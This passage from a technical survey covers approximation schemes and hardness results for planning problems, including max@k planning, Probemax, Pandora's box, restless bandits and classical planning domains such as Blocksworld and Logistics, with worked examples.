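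Subtraction has no such rule, because two large terms can nearly cancel. This is one reason the method requires non-negative costs. Halman and Nannicini (2018), in *Toward breaking the curse of dimensionality*, cite a stochastic dynamic program with both positive and negative costs that is hard to approximate within any constant factor.

### Many decisions but only one state variable

Halman and Nannicini's own scheme covers problems with convex costs in which the state is a single real number but each decision may have many components. In one example, a central store of liquid natural gas supplies several locations through a network. The state is the amount in the store, and a decision specifies the flow along every connection. A linear program finds the best flows for a given amount. Because the cost function is convex, the algorithm can connect the stored points with straight lines instead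 of steps.

When demands are random at many locations, even computing the exact distribution of their weighted sum is hard. Halman and Nannicini approximate this distribution, also with K-approximation sets, by adding one random variable at a time. The variables must be independent, because the problem can be APX-hard when they are dependent, and then it has no PTAS unless P = NP.

The method does not extend to states with two numbers, such as the amounts in two stores, if the algorithm can only query the values of the cost functions at individual points. On a U × U grid, Halman and Nannicini construct at least about 2^√U increasing convex functions, each equal to 1 on a different set of points and at least 2 everywhere else. An approximation within a factor below 2 determines where the function equals 1, so each function needs a different approximation, and some of these take about √U bits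 to store. For U = 10¹², that is a million bits, although 80 bits are enough to specify a point on the grid. Problems of this kind therefore have no PTAS, whether or not P = NP. The proof does not exclude schemes for problems whose costs have a simple formula.

### The best of several attempts

In max@k planning, introduced earlier, the planner makes several attempts of H steps each, and only the best one counts. This changes which policies are optimal. Suppose a safe action earns 1/2 with probability 0.9, a risky action earns 1 with probability 1/4, and both otherwise earn nothing. With two attempts, the best fixed plan is to try each action once, for an expected score of 0.5875. A planner that reacts to the first result can raise this to 0.6075 by starting with the safe action, then choosing the risky one if it succeeds and the safe one again if it fails. Poiani and colleagues show that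 when the number of attempts is large, reacting can improve the expected score by a factor of about 1.24.

Poiani and colleagues prove that the planner needs only the step, the number of the attempt, the current state, the best total from earlier attempts and the running total of the current attempt, rather than the whole history. Both totals are necessary. Suppose that at the last step a safe action adds 1/2 for certain and a risky one adds 1 with probability 1/4. If the running total is 1 and the earlier attempt earned nothing, the safe action is better, because it gives 1.5 against an average of 1.25. If the earlier attempt earned 1.5, the safe action cannot improve the score, so the planner should take the risk. With an earlier best of 1/2, the planner should take the risk if the running total is 0 but play safe if it is 1.

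The scheme described earlier rounds the rewards to limit the number of different totals. If rounding changes each reward by at most κ, it changes the total of an attempt by at most κH. The best total over several attempts also changes by at most κH, regardless of the number of attempts, and so does every policy's expected score. Rounding can therefore overestimate the score of the policy that is best for the rounded rewards by at most κH and underestimate the optimal policy's score by at most κH. That policy's true expected score is thus at most 2κH below the optimum, which is the bound given earlier.

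Poiani and colleagues prove only an additive guarantee, but geometric levels give a relative one. Suppose the planner rounds the running total down after each step to the nearest level, where consecutive levels differ by a factor of 1/(1 − δ). Each attempt's rounded total then lies between (1 − δ)^H times its true total and the true total itself. The same bounds hold for the best total across attempts and for every policy's expected score. With δ = ε/H, the best policy for the rounded totals earns at least (1 − ε) times the optimum. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the rewards, so max@k planning with non-negative rewards has an FPTAS in the strict sense.

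### Why exact max@k planning is hard

The reduction from Subset-Sum needs only two attempts. Given whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ and a target L, suppose the first attempt has earned L + 1. (The actual construction divides all rewards by a constant to keep them between 0 and 1.) In the second attempt, the planner makes one choice at the start:

- The steady option earns 1 + η, where η = 2⁻ⁿ/8.
- The random option earns 0 or 2 with equal probability.

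After that, the planner has no influence. The process adds each wᵢ with probability 1/2 and finally adds L + 3 with probability 1/2. X is the total added.

The score improves only by the amount the second attempt exceeds L + 1. If X is less than L, neither option improves it. If X is greater than L, both options improve it by about X − L on average, and the steady option improves it by η more. If X equals L, the steady option gains η, while the random option gains 1 with probability 1/2, or 1/2 on average.

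The random option is therefore better only if X can equal L, which requires some of the numbers to add up to L. If they do, X equals L with probability at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is enough to outweigh η. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 8, the random option is better because 3 + 5 = 8. For the target 7, the steady option is better because none of the numbers add up to 7.

Finding the right choice is thus NP-hard even with only two sensible options, because their values are hard to compute. The proof by Poiani and colleagues does not support their further conclusion that the exact problem is outside NP. They expect the problem to be in PSPACE, and if it were in PSPACE but outside NP, the two classes would differ, which nobody has proved.

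The scheme reaches any error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. The reduction shows that no algorithm can do so in time polynomial in the number of digits of 1/ε unless P = NP, because such an algorithm could detect the difference between the steady and random options and so solve Subset-Sum. The exact problem may be harder than NP-hardness indicates, and Poiani and colleagues leave open whether it is PSPACE-complete.

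## Problems with a PTAS but no known FPTAS, and problems approximable only to a constant factor

Rounding shrinks a table only if the table is large because of large numbers. When a planner chooses among n different items, the state must also record which items remain, and there are 2ⁿ possible subsets regardless of the items' values. Some of these problems still have a PTAS, but the exponent of its running time grows as ε shrinks. For others, the best known algorithms guarantee only a constant fraction of the optimum, and in some cases a proof rules out a PTAS.

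### Probing random items

In the Probemax problem, n items have independent random values with known distributions. The planner *probes* up to m items one at a time, seeing the value of each, and then receives the highest value found.

Suppose m = 2 and there are three items. Item A is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability, B is always worth 3, and C is worth 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. The best plan that fixes both items in advance is to probe B and C, which earns 3.7 on average. The planner can do better by probing A first. If A is worth 0, the planner probes B and earns 3. If A is worth 4, B cannot improve the result, but probing C raises the average to 4.6. This adaptive policy earns 3.8 on average.

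Probemax is an MDP whose state consists of the best value so far and the set of unprobed items. With 50 items, the input lists only 50 distributions, but there are more than a quadrillion such sets, so value iteration takes exponential time. *Efficient Approximation Schemes for Stochastic Probing and Prophet Problems* (Segev and Singla, 2020) states that finding the best fixed selection is NP-hard and that researchers believe finding the best adaptive policy is harder.

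### Grouping decisions into blocks

Fu, Li and Xu (2018), in *A PTAS for a Class of Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, gave the first PTAS for adaptive Probemax. Their method covers problems in which the state consists of a set of remaining items and a *level*, such as the best value so far, and which meet three conditions:

- The number of levels is a constant.
- The level never falls.
- The expected profit from each item and the final reward are never negative.

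A policy is a decision tree that may have exponentially many branches, but the proof shows that a much smaller tree does almost as well. Suppose there are five levels, and let MAX be the most a planner could expect to earn if it could choose its starting level.

The first step is to cut off very long runs. Each item has some chance of raising the level. The level can rise at most four times, so the sum of these chances over a run is at most 4 on average. The probability that the sum reaches 4/ε is therefore at most ε, and stopping the run when it does loses at most ε · MAX.

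Next, the proof groups items into blocks. As long as the level stays the same, the policy works through a fixed list of items. One can cut this list into blocks with two properties:

- The chances of a rise within a block of several items add up to at most ε².
- For each possible new level, the expected future profit after a rise differs by at most ε² · MAX between any two items in the block.

If an item raises the level, the simplified policy skips the rest of the block and continues as if the last item had caused the rise. The policy loses at most ε² · MAX each time it does this, which is at most four times.

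The number of blocks on any path does not depend on n. The chances add up to about 4/ε at most, so the first property requires on the order of 1/ε³ blocks. The second property needs at most 1/ε² cuts for each level, because the expected profit after a rise to that level can only fall along the list as fewer items remain, and it falls from at most MAX to at least 0. The tree branches after every block, so it has at most 2^(c/ε³) blocks in total, for some constant c.

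### Why 1/ε ends up in the exponent

The algorithm still has to decide which items go into which block. Two rises within one block are so unlikely that the order of its items hardly matters, so the block's effect depends mainly on the sum of its items' chances of reaching each level and the sum of their expected profits. Fu, Li and Xu round each chance down to a multiple of ε⁴/n, so the total error in a block of up to n items is at most ε⁴. They call the list of sums the block's *signature*. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, each sum of chances can take about a million values.

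For every tree shape, a dynamic program goes through the items one by one and decides where to place each. An item may appear in several blocks as long as no run passes through two of those blocks. The table records which combinations of signatures the items processed so far can produce.

The knapsack table needs one running total, but this table needs separate totals for all blocks at once, because an item placed in one block may no longer be available for another. Even with only ten blocks and a million signatures for each, there are 10⁶⁰ combinations. In general, the number of combinations is a power of n whose exponent grows with the number of blocks, and the running time is

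n^(2^(O(1/ε³))).

This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but hopeless in practice. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε³ is 1,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹.

### From arbitrary values to a few levels

Probemax values can be arbitrary numbers, so Fu, Li and Xu first reduce them to a constant number of levels. A simple greedy algorithm gives an estimate E that is at least 40% of the optimum. They round values below E/ε down to multiples of εE, which leaves about 1/ε² levels.

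They replace every value above E/ε with E/ε and raise its probability so that its expected contribution stays the same. For E = 10 and ε = 0.1, a value of 5,000 with probability 1/1,000 becomes a value of 100 with probability 1/20. This changes little because such large values are rare, and finding two in one run is even rarer.

The block method guarantees only an error proportional to MAX, which is now E/ε because a planner could start at the highest level. Running the method with ε² instead of ε makes the error proportional to ε times the optimum, as a PTAS requires.

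The same method gives a weaker kind of guarantee for the stochastic target problem, in which the planner wants the values of up to m items to add up to at least T. The policy it finds reaches the lower target (1 − ε)T with probability at least p − ε, where p is the highest possible probability of reaching T.

Segev and Singla later found an EPTAS for both versions of Probemax. They also divide the items into a bounded number of groups, but treat the placement as assigning jobs to machines with required loads. They can tolerate small errors in these loads, whereas the dynamic program needs signatures whose accuracy increases with n. They left open whether an FPTAS exists.

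Constraints on the selection can rule out an FPTAS. *A PTAS for Non-Adaptive Stochastic Top-$k$ Sum under General Combinatorial Constraints* (2026) transfers hardness from problems without randomness. Suppose item i is worth wᵢ with a tiny probability q and otherwise nothing. Two items almost never both have value, so the expected maximum of a selection is nearly q times its total weight. For ten items with a total weight of 100 and q = 0.001, the expected maximum is between 0.099 and 0.1. An approximation scheme for the random problem therefore also finds selections of nearly maximal weight.

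For the knapsack problem with two capacity limits, this argument rules out an FPTAS unless P = NP, and an EPTAS unless FPT = W[1]. If the selection must consist of the edges between two parts of a graph, it also rules out a PTAS, because no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 of the largest cut unless P = NP. The argument gives no hardness result for plain Probemax, which limits only the number of items, because without randomness one could solve it by taking the heaviest items.

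### Pandora's box

In Pandora's box problem, which Weitzman introduced in 1979, opening box i costs cᵢ and reveals a prize vᵢ. The planner may open any number of boxes and then takes the best prize found. Its reward is that prize minus all opening costs.

This problem has an exact polynomial-time solution. The *index* of a box is the number τ for which

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

A box's index is the value τ at which a planner already holding a prize of τ would break even on average by opening the box. The best policy is to open boxes in decreasing order of index and stop once the best prize found is higher than every remaining index. Suppose box A costs 1 to open and contains 10 or 0 with equal probability, and box B costs 1.5 and contains 6 or 2 with equal probability. The indices are 8 and 3, so the planner opens A first and opens B only if A contains 0. This earns 5.25 on average after opening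 costs.

With *non-obligatory inspection*, the planner may also take a box without opening it. In the example, taking B unopened when A is empty saves 1.5 and raises the average reward to 6. Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that this change makes the problem NP-hard.

An optimal policy still has a short description, which Fu, Li and Liu and Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, found independently. The policy has a list of boxes and a threshold for each step. It opens the boxes in order until one of two things happens:

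- If it finds a prize above the current threshold, it switches to Weitzman's policy for the remaining boxes and no longer considers taking one unopened.
- If it reaches the last box on the list without such a prize, it takes that box unopened.

Given the list, an algorithm can compute the thresholds in polynomial time, so the decision problem is in NP. Finding the order is the hard part, as Fu, Li and Liu prove by a reduction from Partition, the problem of dividing whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number determines the parameters of one box, and an extra box separates the list into two groups. The best order makes the two groups' sums as equal as possible.

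Both papers give a PTAS based on the block method. Opening costs make rounding harder because, like the negative rewards in earlier examples, they can cancel most of the gains. The expected highest prize can be up to n times the optimal reward. Beyhaghi and Cai therefore try every suitable set of rounding points, and the number of these sets also has 1/ε in its exponent. Fu, Li and Liu round up large prizes the planner has already found, but not those in unopened boxes.

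Whether an FPTAS exists is unknown. The NP-hardness proof, which uses Partition, does not rule one out, because Partition is hard only when its numbers are large. *A brief note on FPTAS and strong NP-hardness* (Hetland, 2012) describes strong NP-hardness as the usual obstacle to an FPTAS, but even a proof of strong NP-hardness might not rule one out here, because expected rewards are fractions.

A much simpler method guarantees 80% of the optimum. It chooses in advance at most one box that it will never open but may take unopened, and treats the others as in Weitzman's problem. Beyhaghi and Cai show that the best of these n + 1 policies always achieves this guarantee, and that the bound is tight.

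Restricting the order in which boxes are opened can rule out a PTAS even when inspection is obligatory. *Approximation and Hardness for the Data Validation Problem* (2026) reports that when some boxes must be opened before others, the problem remains easy for tree-like ordering rules, but for general rules it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 0.9997 of the optimum.

### Several ways to inspect an option

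A car buyer can investigate each car by reading reviews, taking a test drive or negotiating with a dealer. Each car is then a small MDP, and the buyer chooses both which car to investigate and how. *The Gittins Index* (2025) identifies the choice of how to investigate as the reason simple index policies fail. Chawla (2026) explains in *Optimization with Costly Information* that the best way to investigate one car can depend on what the buyer has learned about the others.

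Bowers, Lindgren and Waggoner (2025), in *Combinatorial Markov Search*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees nearly half of the optimum. *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap* (2025) raised this to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The improved algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the planner may select several options as long as it selects at most one on average. The algorithm then commits to the method this solution specifies for investigating each option, and an index policy determines the order of investigation.

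The loss arises because the easier problem limits the planner to one option on average, rather than at most one every time. Suppose there are two independent options, each worth 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. In the easier problem, the planner can take every option that is worth 1, for an expected reward of 1. A planner who can take at most one option earns 3/4 on average. With n independent options, each worth 1 with probability 1/n, the expected reward in the easier problem is still 1, but a planner limited to one option earns 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows.

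The best achievable approximation ratio may be higher than 63%. The proof that the problem is NP-hard with two actions per option comes from non-obligatory inspection, which has a PTAS.

All of these guarantees require the options to be independent. If values are correlated, opening a worthless box may reveal where the best prize is. Chawla reports that when the goal is to minimise cost and there are m possible combinations of values, it is hard to guarantee an approximation factor better than order log m.

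### How a constant gap rules out a PTAS

NP-hardness alone does not rule out a PTAS, as Pandora's box shows. To rule one out, a reduction must map yes-instances and no-instances to instances whose optimal values differ by a constant fraction. Ordinary reductions to 3SAT don't guarantee this gap, because an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that satisfies all but one of a million clauses. A PTAS may be slow at the tiny ε needed to distinguish such a formula from a satisfiable one.

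The PCP theorem, on probabilistically checkable proofs, provides the needed gap. For any NP problem, one can rewrite the short proofs so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. Some proof passes every possible test if the answer is "yes", while every supposed proof fails at least half of the tests if the answer is "no".

There are only polynomially many tests, so one can write them all as a single formula whose variables are the bits of the proof. If each test reads ten bits, it takes at most 1,024 clauses of ten literals. Each of these splits into eight clauses of three literals, which gives at most 8,192 clauses per test. Every failed test makes at least one of its clauses false, so for a "no" answer, any assignment leaves at least 1/16,384 of the clauses false, however long the formula is. Håstad's theorem, mentioned earlier, widens the gap to almost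 1/8.

If a planning problem's value changes in proportion to the fraction of satisfied clauses, a gap in that fraction produces a gap in the value. The process that checks one random clause, described in the section on policies with memory, has this property. Its value is 1 for "yes" instances and at most 1 − 1/16,384 for "no" instances, so the planning problem has no PTAS unless P = NP. Chaining many copies of the process is necessary only to rule out constant-factor approximations as well.

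### Keeping the distribution of states concentrated

Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, used a MAX-SAT gap for an objective that is not a sum of rewards. They treat an MDP as a rule for how a probability distribution over states changes with time. In a model of drug absorption, for example, one can measure what share of the molecules is in each state, but cannot follow a single molecule. The planner wants to keep the distribution concentrated after a given number of steps, so it minimises the highest later value of the entropy

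H(p) = −Σ p(s) ln p(s).

The entropy is 0 if one state has probability 1, and ln N if N states are equally likely.

The reduction starts from 3SAT formulas in which each variable appears in at most B clauses, for some constant B. For each formula, either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of them. The MDP has a state for every variable, clause and literal. At the start, the n variable states share almost all the probability, and the clause states share a tiny amount β. The process then moves from a variable state to one of that variable's two literal states, or from a clause state to the state for one of the literals in that clause. After that, the state stays the same.

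If the formula is satisfiable, the variables can move to the literals that a satisfying assignment makes true, and every clause can move to one of these literals, so only n states are occupied. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least m/10 clauses have to move to literals that no variable has moved to, which occupies new states and raises the entropy. Even a small amount of probability moved into an empty state has a noticeable effect. For example, moving 0.01 there from a state with probability 0.5 raises the entropy by about 0.049.

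The clauses also make the occupied states slightly unequal, which lowers the entropy. Akshay and colleagues choose β = e^(−100B²) so that the increase outweighs this reduction. For unsatisfiable formulas, the entropy is then at least 3β higher than the highest value it needs to take for satisfiable ones. A polynomial-time algorithm that detected this difference would imply NP = RP, meaning that a fast randomised algorithm could solve 3SAT with a small chance of error on only one of the two answers. Most researchers consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

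This rules out an additive scheme, but only by ruling out extremely small errors. The proof takes B to be at least 10, so β is at most about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, and the result does not rule out an algorithm with an additive error of 0.01.

The proof does not rule out a PTAS with relative error either. The entropy in these examples is about ln n, so a fixed relative error allows an additive error that grows with n and soon exceeds the gap. An FPTAS is impossible unless NP = RP, because setting ε to about β/ln n would be enough to distinguish the two sides of the gap while keeping 1/ε polynomial in n.

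### Matching requests as they arrive

In online stochastic bipartite matching, a dispatcher has n taxis and receives requests one at a time. The dispatcher knows in advance how likely each request is and how much each taxi would earn from it. When a request arrives, the dispatcher must immediately assign it a free taxi or refuse it. The state includes the set of free taxis, so the flat MDP again has exponentially many states.

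Earlier work compared algorithms with a "prophet" who knows all requests in advance. Suppose there is one taxi and a request worth 1 is sure to arrive, followed with probability 1/100 by a request worth 100. A dispatcher earns 1 on average whether it accepts the first request or waits for the second, while a prophet earns 1.99 on average. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee much more than half of the prophet's reward, even with unlimited computing time.

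*Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) instead compares algorithms with the best policy that does not know the future, as in the rest of planning. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees 0.51 of the optimum, and proves that getting within some constant factor below 1 is PSPACE-hard, which rules out a PTAS unless P = PSPACE. The 2024 survey *Online Matching* gives this constant as about 0.999 and the best guarantee at the time as 0.652. By September 2025 the best guarantee was 0.678, according to *The Keychain Problem* (2025), which also achieves 1 − 1/e when the earnings for a request may be correlated.

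The true limit therefore lies between 0.678 and about 0.999. The hardness holds even if each request either arrives with known earnings or doesn't arrive at all, but it requires many taxis. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (2024) notes that with one taxi and requests in random order, one can get within any constant ε of the optimum.

### Restless bandits

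A restless bandit problem has N processes, called arms, and the planner can activate only some of them at each step. Each arm is a small MDP with two actions, active and passive, and its state can change even under the passive action. With 20 arms of three states each, the combined process has about 3.5 billion states.

An index policy like Weitzman's would be optimal under discounting if passive arms did not change state. When they can, the problem is PSPACE-hard even without randomness, as *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) recounts. Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007) report in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* that it is also PSPACE-hard to approximate within any non-trivial factor. In this respect restless bandits resemble POMDPs more than online matching, where an algorithm can easily guarantee half of the optimum.

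Guha and colleagues found a large exception. In their *feedback* bandits, the planner learns an arm's state only by activating it. For example, a radio that can use one of several channels can detect whether a channel is free only by trying it. This is a POMDP, but each channel changes independently of the others and of the planner's choices. A simple greedy policy earns at least 1/(2 + ε) of the best long-run average reward. For a broader class that they call *monotone* bandits, the guarantee is one half.

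Other research, such as *LP-based policies for restless bandits* (2021), aims for asymptotic optimality, meaning that the loss approaches zero as the number of arms grows. With thousands of arms, this can be more useful than a factor-of-two guarantee, but it does not bound the relative error on every input.

### Looking ahead at transitions

Extra information can also make planning harder. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) study a planner that, before each action, sees which states it would actually reach under every sequence of the next ℓ actions. A driver with live traffic data has this kind of information.

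Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.3 and to a state worth 2 otherwise, while another always leads to a state worth 5. Without look-ahead, the second action is better and earns 5. With one step of look-ahead, the planner takes the first action exactly when it will lead to the better state, and earns 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 5 = 6.5.

With ten states and ten actions, the planner might see any of 10¹⁰ combinations of next states. For ℓ = 1, an algorithm can avoid listing them by sorting all pairs of an action and a next state by value, then computing the probability that each pair is the best one available. This leads to a linear program solvable in polynomial time, for both discounted and average reward.

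Pla and colleagues prove the problem NP-hard for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2. In their construction for ℓ = 2, the planner can wait or go. If it goes, it is offered k random items and can take one. With two steps of look-ahead, the planner sees which items it would be offered, so it can wait for a better set. After going, it also sees the reward each item would give and takes the highest. With a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy is to wait for the set with the highest expected maximum reward.

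Finding this set is Probemax with a fixed selection, which is NP-hard but has an EPTAS. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out a PTAS for look-ahead planning. For discounted rewards, the AISTATS 2026 version by Pla and colleagues lists as open whether a PTAS exists and whether even a constant-factor approximation is impossible.

For a fixed discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling method described earlier for succinct MDPs achieves any fixed additive error in polynomial time. It becomes too slow as the discount factor approaches 1, which is the case the hardness proof uses.

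## Shortest plans in classical planning

In classical planning, nothing is random and the planner knows the state throughout. A task in STRIPS, an early and influential planning language, consists of a set of true-or-false facts, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the planner can take it. Its add effects make facts true and its delete effects make facts false. For example, loading a parcel onto a truck in Paris requires both to be in Paris. It makes "parcel in truck" true and "parcel in Paris" false.

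A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which every goal fact is true. The aim is to find a plan with few actions or a low total cost. A set of n facts can describe 2ⁿ states, so it represents the state space succinctly.

### Any guarantee requires finding a plan

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a machine can guess the plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter.

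As with policies of positive value, an algorithm that guarantees a plan with cost at most c times the minimum must return a plan whenever one exists, so it also decides whether a plan exists. This holds for any c, so unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor that grows exponentially with the input size.

The difficulty remains even if every task has a plan. If each action costs 1, a shortest plan costs less than 2ⁿ because it never visits a state twice. Adding an emergency action that achieves the goal immediately at a cost of c · 2ⁿ gives every task a plan. An algorithm that overestimates the lowest cost by at most a factor of c then returns less than c · 2ⁿ exactly when the original task has a plan. The emergency cost is short to write down, with only 17 digits for c = 10 and n = 50.

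Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, notes that free actions make it possible to construct tasks that always have a plan of cost 1, but have a plan of cost 0 exactly when a given formula is satisfiable. Finding some plan for these tasks is trivial, but no finite approximation factor is achievable unless P = NP. Aghighi and Bäckström, in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, point out that classical complexity theory does not separate planning with free actions from planning without them, because finding a cheapest plan is PSPACE-complete in both cases. If all costs are positive integers, a plan of cost k has at most k actions, whereas with free actions even a plan of cost 0 may be exponentially long.

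In some domains, plans grow too long for any polynomial-time algorithm to print, whether or not P = NP. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a plan always exists and its minimum length is known, but 64 discs take 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Helmert found the same problem in Assembly, a domain about building objects from parts. Some parts have to be installed temporarily and then removed, and in one family of tasks the plan for stage n includes complete plans for stages n − 1 and n − 2. The length therefore grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, which exceed 10²⁰ by stage 100.

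When plans are short and action costs are low, the integer argument against an FPTAS applies, because an FPTAS would find an optimal plan in polynomial time. For most standard domains, the remaining question is whether a PTAS or a constant-factor approximation is possible.

### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, towers of blocks stand on a table. A move takes the top block of a tower and puts it on another tower or on the table, which has room for every block. The following example has six blocks, with each tower written from top to bottom.

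| | Towers |
|---|---|
| Start | A–B–C, D–E–F |
| Goal | D–C, E–B, A–F |

A block is misplaced unless it and everything below it are already in their final positions. Here C and F are in place and the other four are misplaced.

A simple algorithm moves every misplaced block to the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. In the example, it moves A, B, D and E to the table, then E onto B, D onto C and A onto F. B stays on the table, so the total is seven moves. The algorithm moves no block more than twice, and any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. This bound is tight because the algorithm takes two moves instead of one when the only task is to move one block from one tower to another.

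The shortest plan for the example has five moves. It puts A and B on the table, then D on C, E on B and A on F. Four moves are not enough, because only A and D can move first, and other blocks still cover their destinations. Moving D and E out of the way instead of A would take six moves.

The hard part is choosing which blocks to move out of the way. Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, and a reduction from the feedback arc set problem shows why. That problem, itself NP-hard, is to find the fewest arrows whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. In the reduction, each vertex has a tower. Each arrow from u to v has two blocks, a traveller in the upper part of u's tower and a base in the lower part of v's tower. In the goal, every base stands on the table with its traveller on top.

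A traveller can go straight to its base only after all travellers have left v's tower. The arrows whose travellers go straight there therefore cannot form a cycle, since each tower in the cycle would have to lose its last traveller before the preceding tower did. The other travellers need an extra move, and removing their arrows breaks every cycle. Conversely, if removing a set of arrows breaks every cycle, the towers can be cleared in an order that requires extra moves only for the travellers of those arrows. The shortest plan's length is thus the number of misplaced blocks plus the size of the smallest such set. In the example, A is the traveller for an arrow from the first tower to the second, and D and E are the travellers for two arrows back. Removing A's arrow breaks every cycle, so the shortest plan has 4 + 1 = 5 moves.

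Selman showed that Blocksworld has no PTAS either unless P = NP, so its best guarantee is a constant factor.

### The competition domains

Helmert and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to the test domains of the first four International Planning Competitions. The table gives the best guarantee for plan length that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve if P ≠ NP.

| Best guarantee | Domains |
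|---|---|
| shortest plan | Gripper, Movie, PSR, Schedule, two special cases of Promela |
| PTAS but not the shortest plan | none |
| constant factor but no PTAS | Blocksworld, Depots, Logistics, Satellite, Zenotravel, two versions of Miconic-10 |
| polynomial factor but no constant factor | Driverlog, Grid, Rovers |
| none, since even finding a plan is too hard | Airport, Assembly, FreeCell, Mystery, MysteryPrime, Pipesworld, general Promela, the full version of Miconic-10 |

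In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. Carrying two at a time is optimal, so 100 balls need 200 actions for picking up and dropping and 99 for moving between rooms. Schedule, which is about processing objects on machines, has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding shortest plans, but it is too slow to use. Objects with the same properties and goals are interchangeable, so the algorithm only needs to count the objects of each kind. However, there are 614,400 kinds, and Helmert gives a running time of about n^614,400.

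In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver parcels. The proof that it has no PTAS needs only one truck, which can drive directly between any two locations. Each vertex of a given graph becomes a location, and each edge becomes two parcels, one to be sent in each direction. The truck starts at a separate location. To exchange the parcels between u and v, it must visit at least one of them twice, so the locations it visits twice form a vertex cover. For a triangle, the smallest vertex cover has two vertices, and the shortest plan has 17 actions, of which 12 load or unload parcels, three are first visits and two are second visits.

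If every vertex has two or three edges, the smallest cover accounts for at least 1/16 of the shortest plan. A plan with a relative error of ε therefore gives a cover with a relative error of at most 16ε. Vertex cover has no PTAS on such graphs unless P = NP, so neither does Logistics.

This gives a weak lower bound. Helmert calculates that it rules out only factors below 1.000111, while the best algorithm for one truck achieves 7/6. That algorithm draws an arrow from each parcel's origin to its destination and chooses locations to visit twice, at least one on every cycle. It first picks locations with three or more arrows, removing each location and its arrows, until any remaining cycles are separate. It then picks one location from each remaining cycle, which is optimal. The first stage adds at most one visit for every three parcels, which already need six loading and unloading actions,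 so the plan is at most 1/6 longer than the shortest one. For several cities with trucks and aeroplanes, Helmert proves a factor of 4/3.

In Driverlog, trucks need drivers, who can also walk along footpaths. Helmert's reduction starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest given sets that together contain every element. Each element becomes a parcel. To deliver the parcels for a set, the driver has to walk down a long footpath to a truck that can reach them. If the footpaths are long enough, the plan's length is almost proportional to the number of sets chosen. Set cover has no constant-factor approximation unless P = NP, so neither does Driverlog. Delivering one parcel at a time gives a constant-factor approximation in Logistics, but in Driverlog it can produce plans far longer than the shortest one, because one walk may be enough to deliver a hundred parcels.

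In the Mystery domain, each location has a limited supply of fuel. Suppose each location has enough fuel for one departure, and a truck starts with a parcel for every other location. The truck can't leave any location twice, so it can deliver every parcel only by following a path that visits each location exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has such a Hamiltonian path is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find a plan of any quality unless P = NP.

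Fuel limits make the same difference across 180 variants of transport and route planning that Helmert studied. Without them, a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan within a polynomial factor of the optimum. A constant factor is possible if all vehicles can use the same roads at the same cost and each can carry either one item or any number. None of the variants has a PTAS on arbitrary road maps unless P = NP, but a PTAS exists for one vehicle that only has to visit certain locations if the road map is planar or a grid.

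### Planning without delete effects

Many planners guide their search with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. One way to get this estimate is to ignore delete effects, so that a truck that drives from Paris to Lyon ends up in both cities at once. Any plan for the original problem also works in this simplified one, so the cost of the cheapest simplified plan, known as h⁺, never exceeds the true cost.

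Finding a delete-free plan is easy, because the planner can keep taking actions that add new facts until the goal holds or no action adds any. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within any constant factor, again by reduction from set cover. Each set becomes an action that has no preconditions and makes the facts for its elements true. The goal is to make all these facts true, so a shortest plan corresponds to a smallest set cover.

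Delete-free planning with positive action costs can be approximated within a factor of n, the number of facts. Let t be the smallest number such that actions costing at most t are enough to reach the goal. Every plan contains an action that costs at least t, so the optimal cost is at least t. A plan that uses only actions costing at most t, each of which adds a new fact, has at most n actions and costs at most nt.

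Even an exact value of h⁺ can be far below the true cost. For the Towers of Hanoi with 64 discs, a standard encoding has fewer than 3,000 facts, so a delete-free plan needs fewer than 3,000 actions, while a real plan needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In the competition domains, however, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, found that h⁺ is usually proportional to the true cost, whereas some other common heuristics can underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors. Bäckström and colleagues recommend studying heuristics as approximation algorithms for this reason, but the accuracy of h⁺ is separate from the difficulty of computing it.

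*How Good is Almost Perfect?* considers heuristics that are never wrong by more than a fixed number of actions. In competition domains where finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, computing such a heuristic in polynomial time would imply P = NP, because a fixed error becomes a negligible relative error as plans get longer.

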